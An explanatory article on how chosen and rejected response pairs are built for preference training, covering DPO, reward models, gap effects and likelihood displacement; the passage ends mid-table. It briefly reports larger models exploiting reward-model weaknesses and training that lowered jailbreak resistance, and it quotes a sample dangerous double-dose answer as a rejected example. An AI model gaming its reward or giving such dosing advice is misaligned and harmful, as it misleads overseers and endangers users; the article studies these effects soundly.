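# How Chosen and Rejected Response Pairs Are Built for Preference Training

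## What a preference pair is and how it is used in training

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one as worse (the rejected response). After a language model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers use collections of these pairs, sometimes hundreds of thousands, to adjust the model so that it writes more responses like the chosen ones and fewer like the rejected ones. What the model learns depends on where the two responses come from, who or what judges which is better, and which responses are paired.

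Take a user who asks: "I forgot my tablet this morning. Should I take two tonight?" The chosen response is: "Generally no. Two doses at once can give you too much of the medicine, so ask your pharmacist what to do about the one you missed." Here are three candidates for the rejected response:

- (a) a clumsy answer with the same advice: "No, mostly you should not do two, that is mostly not what to do. A pharmacist is someone you could maybe ask about the missed one."
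- (b) a dangerous answer in the same style and at the same length: "Generally yes. Two doses at once will make up for the medicine you missed, so take both tonight and return to your normal schedule tomorrow."
- (c) gibberish: "Tablet of the seven lamp, dose dose window yes."

All three are worse than the chosen response, so each would make a correctly labelled pair with it. But they are worse by different amounts and for different reasons. The clumsy answer is still acceptable advice that ranks lower. The dangerous answer is clearly undesirable, meaning it fails a standard we could state in advance, such as not telling people to take a double dose. The gibberish fails nearly any standard. The gap is the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses.

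### Imitation comes first

Before preference pairs come into play, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They gather prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them, by lowering the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model built on GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and used their demonstrations on some 13,000 prompts. SFT on the missed-dose question would present the model with the pharmacist advice and nothing else. No part of the data would mark doubling the dose as a mistake.

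Comparisons supply that missing half, and they are often cheaper to collect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as steering a robot with many joints. The same is true of much writing, since many people who could not write a sound answer about medicines could still pick the better of two.

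### From comparisons to scores

Training on comparisons needs a rule that connects a verdict with a number. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

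The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Suppose the chosen answer about the missed dose has a score of 2, the clumsy answer 1, the dangerous answer −1 and the gibberish −4. The model then predicts that raters will prefer the chosen answer to the clumsy one 73% of the time and to the dangerous one 95% of the time, and that they will pick the gibberish over the chosen answer about once in 400 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving an estimate of who will win. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction.

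A tired rater may click the wrong button even when one answer is gibberish, but in the Bradley-Terry model the chance of an error approaches zero as the difference between the answers grows. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

One use of preference pairs is to fit a reward model, a model that gives any response a numerical score. Ouyang and colleagues took their fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, and trained the rest to output a single number. The loss for each pair was

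$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

with $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser) and $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters. It is small when the winner's score is well above the loser's. To save time, the contractors ranked four to nine responses at once, and a ranking of four splits into 6 pairs, a ranking of nine into 36. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together instead. Trained contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. In a test with several reward models, each predicted the verdicts of the contractors it had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of other contractors about 70% of the time.

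The reward model is then used to train the language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm also penalizes drift from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

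### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, keeps the goal of RLHF, high reward with limited drift, and begins from a known fact about that goal. The model that best meets it takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts. Solving this for the reward gives

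$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The reward-model loss becomes a loss on the language model itself. Let $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the change in a response's log-probability since training began. The loss is then

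$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big),$$

averaged over all pairs. The loss falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, accordingly sorts the field into two-stage methods, which fit a reward model and then optimise against it, and one-stage methods such as DPO.

The gradient, which gives the direction in which each pair pushes the model, is

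$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_l) - \Delta(y_w)]\big)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is above one half when the trained model favours the rejected response more than the reference model does, and it shrinks as the trained model shifts toward the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

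For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has so far raised the log-probability of the pharmacist advice by 2 and lowered that of the dangerous answer by 3. The pharmacist advice is now about seven times as likely as before, and the dangerous answer is about a twentieth as likely.

| | Start of training | After these changes |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability change, chosen | 0 | +2 |
| Log-probability change, rejected | 0 | −3 |
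| Input to the logistic function | 0 | 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 |
| Preference probability | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Remaining gradient weight | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Even after such large shifts, the pair keeps about three quarters of its initial weight. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so a pair always has some effect on the model. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the chosen answer had fallen by 3 and the rejected one by 8, the last four rows would be the same.

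### What the label leaves out

At the start of training, the trained model is still identical to the reference model, so both log-probability changes are zero, the loss is 0.69 and the weight is 0.50, whether the rejected response is the dangerous answer, the clumsy one or the gibberish. The loss depends on which response was preferred, but not on by how much or why. Any difference between a lesson about overdoses and a lesson about tidy sentences has to come from the words of the two responses.

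In principle, repeated comparisons could recover the size of the gap between two answers. If 100 raters compare the same two answers and 73 prefer one of them, the difference between their Bradley-Terry scores is about 1. A single verdict doesn't show how large the gap is. Christiano and colleagues let their raters declare a tie, which counted as half a win for each side, but gave them no way to mark one side as much better than the other.

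Some datasets record more than which response was preferred. HelpSteer3, which supplied 40,000 of the 82,000 pairs used to train the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), includes a score for each pair from −3 to 3, where the extremes mean that one response is much better. The InstructGPT contractors also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts or harmful advice. The standard losses do not use this extra information, but some newer reward models do. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is a generative reward model, meaning a language model that writes its assessment as text, and its training rewards it for predicting a helpfulness score for each response as well as the ranking.

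### Whose responses the pairs contain

In reinforcement learning, the acting model is called a policy, which is where the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from. A response is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it, and off-policy if another model or a person did. For example, if the model being trained samples several answers to the missed-dose question and two of them form the pair, the pair is on-policy. If a pharmacist writes the chosen answer, that answer is off-policy.

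Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as starting with on-policy data, meaning that two responses are sampled from the reference model and people judge which is better. They add that practitioners would like to reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from a model that isn't available. For that case they recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the model that produced the data. On-policy data also becomes outdated, because once training has changed the model, earlier samples no longer show what it would write now. RLHF is less affected because its last step always scores fresh responses from the current model, even if the reward model was trained on another model's responses.

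The evidence on using on-policy data for DPO is mixed. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that a mismatch between the data and the model hurts DPO more than it hurts reinforcement learning, but also findings that relying heavily on on-policy data can make DPO unstable.

### From video clips to current models

The method began with people comparing behaviour. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and robot simulations. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Researchers then applied the method to text, including summaries, and in 2022 used it to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In 2023 DPO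 removed the need for a separate reward model. By then some researchers had replaced human raters with language models that followed a written rubric, and several open model families were later trained on preference labels from such models.

Post-training now uses preference pairs alongside reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code against tests, so no comparison is necessary. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes the typical recipe as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the same order. For the versions that reason at length before answering, the developers built pairs on 200,000 prompts, taking the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of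 the same family. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks after SFT alone, 71.9 after SFT and RLVR, and 74.1 after SFT, DPO and RLVR. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that the pairs added something the verifiable rewards did not.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes another Olmo 3 mixture, which combines 125,000 pairs made by the same large-against-small rule, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The order of training stages also varies. *Limite 1B* (2026) puts one pass of DPO after distillation from a teacher model and before a series of SFT and reinforcement-learning phases, and it averages log-probabilities over the length of a response instead of summing them. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compares ten technical reports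 from April 2025 to April 2026 and finds that image generators have converged on DPO combined with a reinforcement-learning algorithm for their last training stage.

Reward models are still used mainly where no program can check the answer, as with the missed-dose question. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an openly available reward model for open-ended quality but leaves out instruction-following prompts, because the reward model could not reliably detect whether a response met complex constraints. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also keeps RLHF alongside RLVR. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger predecessor, for which several rounds of RLHF produced a specialised chat model that the final model then learned from. The developers found that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially if it was smaller. They responded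 by adding training data and building a reward model on Ultra itself.

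## What training learns from the difference between two responses

Each DPO update subtracts the gradient of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, so whatever the two responses have in common tends to cancel out, and the model learns from the differences.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In the missed-dose example, the pharmacist advice begins "Generally no. Two doses at once can give you", and the dangerous answer begins "Generally yes. Two doses at once will make up". "Generally" follows the same prompt in both, so the subtraction removes it exactly. The next words, "no" and "yes", are alternatives at the same position. The four words after them match again, but they follow a different word in each answer, so they cancel only approximately. Most of the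 remaining difference concerns whether to double the dose.

When the rejected response is gibberish, it has little in common with the chosen one, so hardly anything cancels. Most of the update pushes the model towards writing grammatical English that stays on topic, which it already does, and only a small part concerns the advice about overdoses.

### The ratio formula

Pan and colleagues worked out which model DPO would produce if training reached its optimum. For a single prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the share of chosen responses that are $y$, and $\pi_l(y)$ the share of rejected responses that are $y$. Assume the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from these distributions.

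Now take any two responses, $a$ and $b$. A pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected turns up with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse pair with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. When the two meet, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are therefore

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \frac{\pi_w(a)/\pi_l(a)}{\pi_w(b)/\pi_l(b)}.$$

For these pairs, DPO's predicted probability that $a$ wins is $\sigma(\beta[\Delta(a)-\Delta(b)])$, where $\Delta$ is again the change in log-probability since training began. A logarithmic loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency, so at the optimum $\beta[\Delta(a)-\Delta(b)]$ equals the logarithm of the odds above. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) states that, for any two responses, the trained model's odds equal the reference model's odds times the preference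 odds raised to the power $1/\beta$.

The odds split into one factor for $a$ and one for $b$, so a single choice satisfies every pair of responses at once. Set $\Delta(y)$ to $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}$ plus a constant, and exponentiate:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Pan and colleagues derive the same formula by calculus, without assuming that the raters' verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, had earlier derived the special case in which the rejected responses come from the reference model. In that case, when $\beta$ is 1, the trained model reproduces the distribution of chosen responses.

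Suppose a model can give only three answers to the missed-dose question, and the reference model gives each a third of the time. The raters sometimes choose the dangerous answer by mistake.

| | Pharmacist advice | Clumsy answer | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen responses | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Share of rejected responses | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Ratio | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
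| Optimum with β = 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | about one in a billion |

The clumsy answer makes up 30% of the chosen responses. That share would matter a lot in supervised fine-tuning, but it has no effect here because the answer is just as common among the rejected responses. The answer still almost disappears when $\beta$ is 0.1. The pharmacist advice beats it by only two to one, but an exact optimum raises that ratio to the power $1/\beta$, and $2^{10}$ is 1,024. According to Pan and colleagues, practitioners commonly set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, so an exact optimum would turn modest majorities into near certainties.

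Pan and colleagues also show that RLHF would reach the same distribution if its reward were $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$. This reward is high for responses that are typical of the chosen set and untypical of the rejected set, regardless of their quality.

The formula also works in reverse. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives which rejected responses would lead DPO to a target model $\pi^*$ if the chosen responses come from the reference model: $\pi_l \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi^*)^{\beta}$. For example, let $\beta$ be 0.1, and let the goal be to make a fault a thousand times rarer relative to all other responses. Since $1000^{0.1}$ is about 2, the rejected set would in theory only need to contain the fault about twice as often, relative to other responses, as the chosen set does.

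### Where real training departs from the formula

Independence holds fairly well when two different models each write one response to the same prompt, as in Olmo 3, where a large model's answer is chosen and a small model's is rejected. It fails when one model writes both responses and a judge picks the better. Suppose every pair contains one safe and one dangerous answer, and the judge prefers the safe one 95% of the time. The safe answer then makes up 95% of the chosen responses and 5% of the rejected ones, a ratio of 19, and the dangerous answer has a ratio of 1/19. With $\beta$ at 1 and a neutral reference model, the formula would put the odds of the safe answer at 361 to 1, but the true optimum is 19 to 1, which matches the labels. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that a unique DPO optimum still exists when a judge labels the samples, provided every response has some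 chance of appearing. In general, though, that optimum has no explicit formula.

Real training also stops long before the optimum, usually after one or two passes over the data. Stopping early helps because most datasets contain only one pair per prompt. Each response then appears only as chosen or only as rejected, so its ratio is infinite or zero, and the loss would keep falling as long as training continued.

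Most possible responses appear in neither set, and for them the ratio is zero divided by zero. Pan and colleagues prove that the loss does not push the probability of such a response up or down if we treat each response's probability as a separate quantity. But a neural network computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses in neither set.

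### Three headings over two

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) experimented with a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Their prompts ended with a request for bolded sections. They had the same model write the training responses with an exact number of sections and checked the count automatically, which gave them 16,384 training examples. They then trained the model in several ways and counted the sections it wrote for new prompts.

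| Training | Average number of bold sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three sections lowered the number of sections it wrote, since it already wrote almost six. Training it to prefer those same responses to ones with two sections raised the number to 81. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels almost eliminated headings. When both responses in each pair had three sections, the number barely changed, as we would expect if properties shared by both responses cancel.

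The pairs show only that three headings are better than two, not that three is the right number, and the model went on to write far more headings than any response in the data. The ratio formula doesn't predict this, because responses with 80 headings appear in neither the chosen nor the rejected set, and the loss places no limit on their probability. A model can therefore go well past its chosen responses, at least on something as simple as a count of headings, although Pan and colleagues call it unreasonable to expect a model to end up much better than those responses.

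The size of the jump is less reliable than its direction. Imitation also overshot, from nine sections to almost 25, so the contrast between responses can't be the only cause of overshooting. Geng and colleagues also tried several learning rates and values of $\beta$ and kept the best on validation prompts. The change in direction is harder to explain away, because the same three-section responses lowered the count under imitation and raised it under comparison.

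More headings did not mean better answers, although the training worked perfectly by the researchers' chosen measure. In one example, about a graph theory problem, the model went from 5 bold sections to 89 by putting nearly every word in bold, which made the text almost unreadable.

### Differences nobody meant to teach

In that experiment, the model was meant to learn from the difference in heading count. In an ordinary dataset, it could learn from that difference by accident. If the chosen responses are more accurate and also have more headings, both differences predict the label, and DPO cannot separate the one the builders intended from the other.

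The pairs with three sections on each side suggest a remedy, which is to match the two responses on everything except the intended lesson. This is why the dangerous answer about the missed dose has the same style and length as the pharmacist advice. Not every pair has to match. Under the ratio formula, a property has no effect if it is equally common in both sets and unrelated to anything else that separates them, even if individual pairs differ in it. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single fixed pair of generators can upset that balance throughout a dataset.

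Stephan and colleagues built pairs whose intended difference was stated in written feedback, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". A model answered a relevant prompt and then revised its answer to follow the feedback. The original became the rejected response and the revision the chosen one, so most of the difference between them came from the feedback. The pairs included no examples of where the feedback did not apply, so training on them alone could lead the model to make the change where it did not belong. The researchers therefore also trained the model to keep its original answers to other prompts, some of them closely related to the feedback. This reduced unwanted changes by 30% compared with earlier methods.

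Even when the people building the pairs know what the label stands for, the model may learn something else. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from a 4-billion-parameter model and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which had scored about 71.1% on mathematics beforehand. They built pairs in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Choosing right answers over wrong ones raised the score most, to 73.0%, and choosing wrong answers over other wrong ones raised it least, to 71.9%. Choosing wrong answers over right ones also raised the score.

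Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. That may be true of pairs from two different models, but it doesn't explain the backwards pairs well. One model wrote both solutions, and nothing in the set-up would make its wrong solutions better reasoned than its right ones. A general effect of training on these solutions, whatever the labels, would explain the result at least as well. The best and worst of the four combinations differ by about one percentage point.

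### How two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also tested general quality. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The larger model had written every chosen response itself, so none could be better than what it already wrote. Its average over eight benchmarks still rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preference labels lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the results follow the same pattern as the heading experiment.

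To explain how such gains are possible, they studied logistic regression, a simple classifier for which they could prove the result. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution, and its correct label depends on which side of a flat boundary it lies. The vector $\theta^*$, which is perpendicular to that boundary, represents the correct classifier. Any model is also a vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$, falling from 100% at 0° to the level of random guessing at 90°.

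A student learns from two teachers, of which one is more accurate. For each input, the better teacher's label $y_c$ is the chosen response and the weaker teacher's label $y_r$ is the rejected one. The loss is a simplified preference loss, without DPO's reference model or logistic function, and its gradient for one input is $-(y_c - y_r)\,x$. Wherever the teachers agree, this is zero. Averaged over all inputs, the update moves the student in the direction

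$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert},$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the weaker one. Write $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of their angles to the truth. The part of $v$ that points along the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, however bad both may be.

In a two-dimensional example, the truth is (1, 0), the student is (0.8, 0.6), the better teacher is (0.6, 0.8) and the weaker teacher is (0.3, 0.95). The student and the two teachers are about 80%, 70% and 60% accurate, respectively, and all three err on the same side of the truth. Imitation pulls the student towards a teacher, and we can roughly represent this by adding the teacher's vector to the student's.

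| Change to the student | Angle to the truth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37° | 80% |
| Add the better teacher | 45° | 75% |
| Add the weaker teacher | 55° | 70% |
| Add the better teacher and subtract the weaker | 22° | 88% |
| The same, but the weaker teacher is (0.3, −0.95) | 65° | 64% |

Either teacher alone makes the student worse, but their difference, (0.3, −0.15), improves it because subtracting the weaker teacher removes their shared error.

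In the last row the method fails, although both teachers are exactly as accurate as before. The weaker teacher now errs on the opposite side, so subtracting it pushes the student further into its own mistake. Geng and colleagues prove that the student improves, with high probability, if training stops in time, $d$ is large enough and

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle > 0.$$

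Here $\alpha_0$ is the cosine of the student's angle to the truth, and the errors $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the components of the three unit vectors perpendicular to the truth. The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student improves. The second term is large when the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's error. The left side is about 0.18 in the successful case and −0.73 in the failed one.

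Such alignment is rare when there are many dimensions, because two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. For a student with 80% accuracy and random teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs will help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. The proof assumes random teachers, but language models learn from overlapping text and often from one another's outputs. A teacher could easily share mistakes with the student, and the proof gives no estimate of how often that happens.

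As with the bold headings, moving in the direction of the difference helps only up to a point, so training also has to stop in time. If it continues long enough, the student's vector ends up pointing along $v$ itself. For those same teachers with unrelated errors, a classifier pointing along $v$ would be right only about 58% of the time, worse than either teacher.

The proof also assumes that the chosen teacher is better by the measure we care about, but a model that is better by one measure can be worse by another. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, which improved its general benchmark scores. But the larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak (prompt into bypassing its safety training), with an average resistance of 57.6 on three tests, against 71.1 for the smaller one.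 After training on these pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Pairs from two Llama models also lowered resistance, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama model was harder to jailbreak, so some of the fall with the Qwen pairs probably has another cause.

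## Problems with rejected responses that are only slightly worse

In preference training, a model learns from the difference between two responses, so it learns little from a pair that is nearly equal in quality. The label on such a pair is also more likely to be wrong, and training on it can make the model less likely to give good answers. These are the main reasons for choosing a rejected response that is clearly worse than the chosen one, although some have stronger evidence than others.

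### Near ties and wrong labels

Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters prefer the worse response about 45% of the time when the two scores differ by 0.2, and less than 5% of the time when they differ by 3. A reversed label trains the model toward the worse response, so it roughly cancels a correct label on a similar pair.

| Score difference | Reversed labels | Correct minus reversed labels, per 100 pairs |
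|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45.0% | 10 |
| 1 (pharmacist advice over clumsy answer) | 26.9% | 46 |
| 3 (pharmacist advice over dangerous answer) | 4.7% | 91 |

Mislabeling a single pair does little harm when the two responses are almost equally good. But most of the training on such pairs is wasted, and the smaller the difference in quality, the more incidental differences between the responses influence what the model learns.

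More raters would help, but a near tie needs many of them, and most datasets have only one verdict per pair. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that an evenly matched pair needs 97 verdicts to estimate its win probability to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. A pair in which raters favour one response nine times out of ten needs 35.

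Lin and colleagues therefore tried leaving out the pairs with small differences. They trained a first reward model on HH-RLHF, a set of 160,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used its scores to estimate the difference within each pair. To check whether pairs with small differences had more doubtful labels, they had GPT-4 compare the responses in 512 of the pairs, 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, GPT-4 chose the same response all 12 times on fewer than 40%, and it agreed with the original human labels less than half the time. Among the fifth with the largest differences, it chose the same response every time on more than half and agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. With only about 100 pairs in each fifth, the agreement on the closest pairs was about what chance would produce.

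Reward models trained on the filtered data had higher "calibrated accuracy", and GPT-4 judged the language models trained with them to be better too. This held for three base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers report similar results for DPO. Calibrated accuracy is the win probability calculated from the reward model's own scores, so it can rise just because the model becomes more confident. GPT-4's judgments of the language models are better evidence.

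The theory behind the filter is less convincing. Lin and colleagues compare the usual loss, which treats every label as certain, with a loss that uses each pair's true win probability $p$. If the reward model's scores are right and differ by $d$, the error for a pair, meaning the difference between the two losses, is $(1-p)\,d$. They average $1-p$ and $d$ separately and conclude that a higher $p$ means a smaller error. But $d$ rises with $p$. The error is 0.09 for a score difference of 0.2, 0.28 for a difference of 1.3, and 0.14 for a difference of 3, so by this measure the closest pairs are not the worst ones.

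*Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (Diwan, Ergen and colleagues, 2025) filtered pairs without a reward model. It computed the reference model's average log-probability per token for each response and kept a pair only if the two averages were far enough apart, whichever response the model favoured. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 pairs with quality scores from GPT-4, the kept pairs also tended to have larger differences in those scores. The paper then trained three models with DPO and tested them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10.

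| Model | Score with all pairs | Best score with filtered pairs | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.96 | 7.13 | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.40 | 7.80 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.74 | 7.88 | 57% |

For Mistral, keeping 48% of the pairs gave almost no gain over using all of them. Diwan and colleagues did not test random subsets of the same size, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data. *Olmo 3* reports that on some benchmarks, DPO results peak and then decline as the number of pairs grows.

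But wrong labels are not always a serious problem. Geng and colleagues labelled the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as chosen and those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one as rejected, without checking which answer was better. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels. Relabelling all the pairs to match GPT-4o's judgments changed the trained model's benchmark average from 63.4 to 62.9. If GPT-4o was usually right, training still worked with about a fifth of the labels wrong, probably because the larger model's answers were still better on average.

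### The gap across 21 datasets

Geng and colleagues also measured how training results depend on the gap. They took seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5, which gave an average gap for each dataset. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset with DPO and averaged its results on 11 benchmarks.

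The results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. Pairs from Tülu 3 fit the same curve. Tülu 3 is an open training recipe in which GPT-4o scores responses from many strong models, so the pattern does not depend on labelling by model size. One dataset did worse than its gap would predict. Its chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was much weaker than the model being trained.

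The gap of half a point on a five-point scale is an average over thousands of prompts. Some pairs have an obvious winner, and in others the smaller model wrote the better answer.

The curve may arise because nearly equal responses differ mostly in ways unrelated to quality, so that even correctly labeled pairs would mainly teach the model about wording and other incidental features. But label noise would produce a similar curve, because the smaller model writes the better answer more often when the two models are close in ability. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also did not vary the gap alone, since the largest gaps tend to involve the smallest models, whose responses differ from those of other models in many ways.

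### When both responses become less likely

Preference training made the model worse on two of the 21 datasets. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32-billion or 14-billion model wrote the rejected ones. Noisy labels or a weak signal could explain why a model failed to improve, but they less easily explain why it got worse.

During training on these two datasets, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that both responses were much better than what the model could write, so training pushed it away from good behaviour. They did not test this idea, and it can't be the full explanation, because the dataset that pairs the 32-billion-parameter model with the 14-billion one also uses two strong models, yet training on it did not make the model worse than it was at the start.

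DPO allows the probabilities of both responses to fall because its loss depends only on the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. Probabilities must add up to one, so whatever probability these two lose goes to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

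"Unintentional Unalignment" shows with one-word answers that DPO can make the preferred response less likely. Small language models were first trained to agree or disagree with a statement, then trained with DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while words such as "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

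To see how this can happen, consider how a language model scores the next token. It has an internal vector that represents the text so far, and another vector for each token in its vocabulary. The better a token's vector matches the internal one, the higher its score. Suppose, in a made-up example, that these vectors have only one coordinate, which stands for agreement: "Yes" is at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". That is −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards agreement. If we keep the tokens' own vectors fixed, a step of size 1 has these effects:

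| Token | Coordinate | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | −1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
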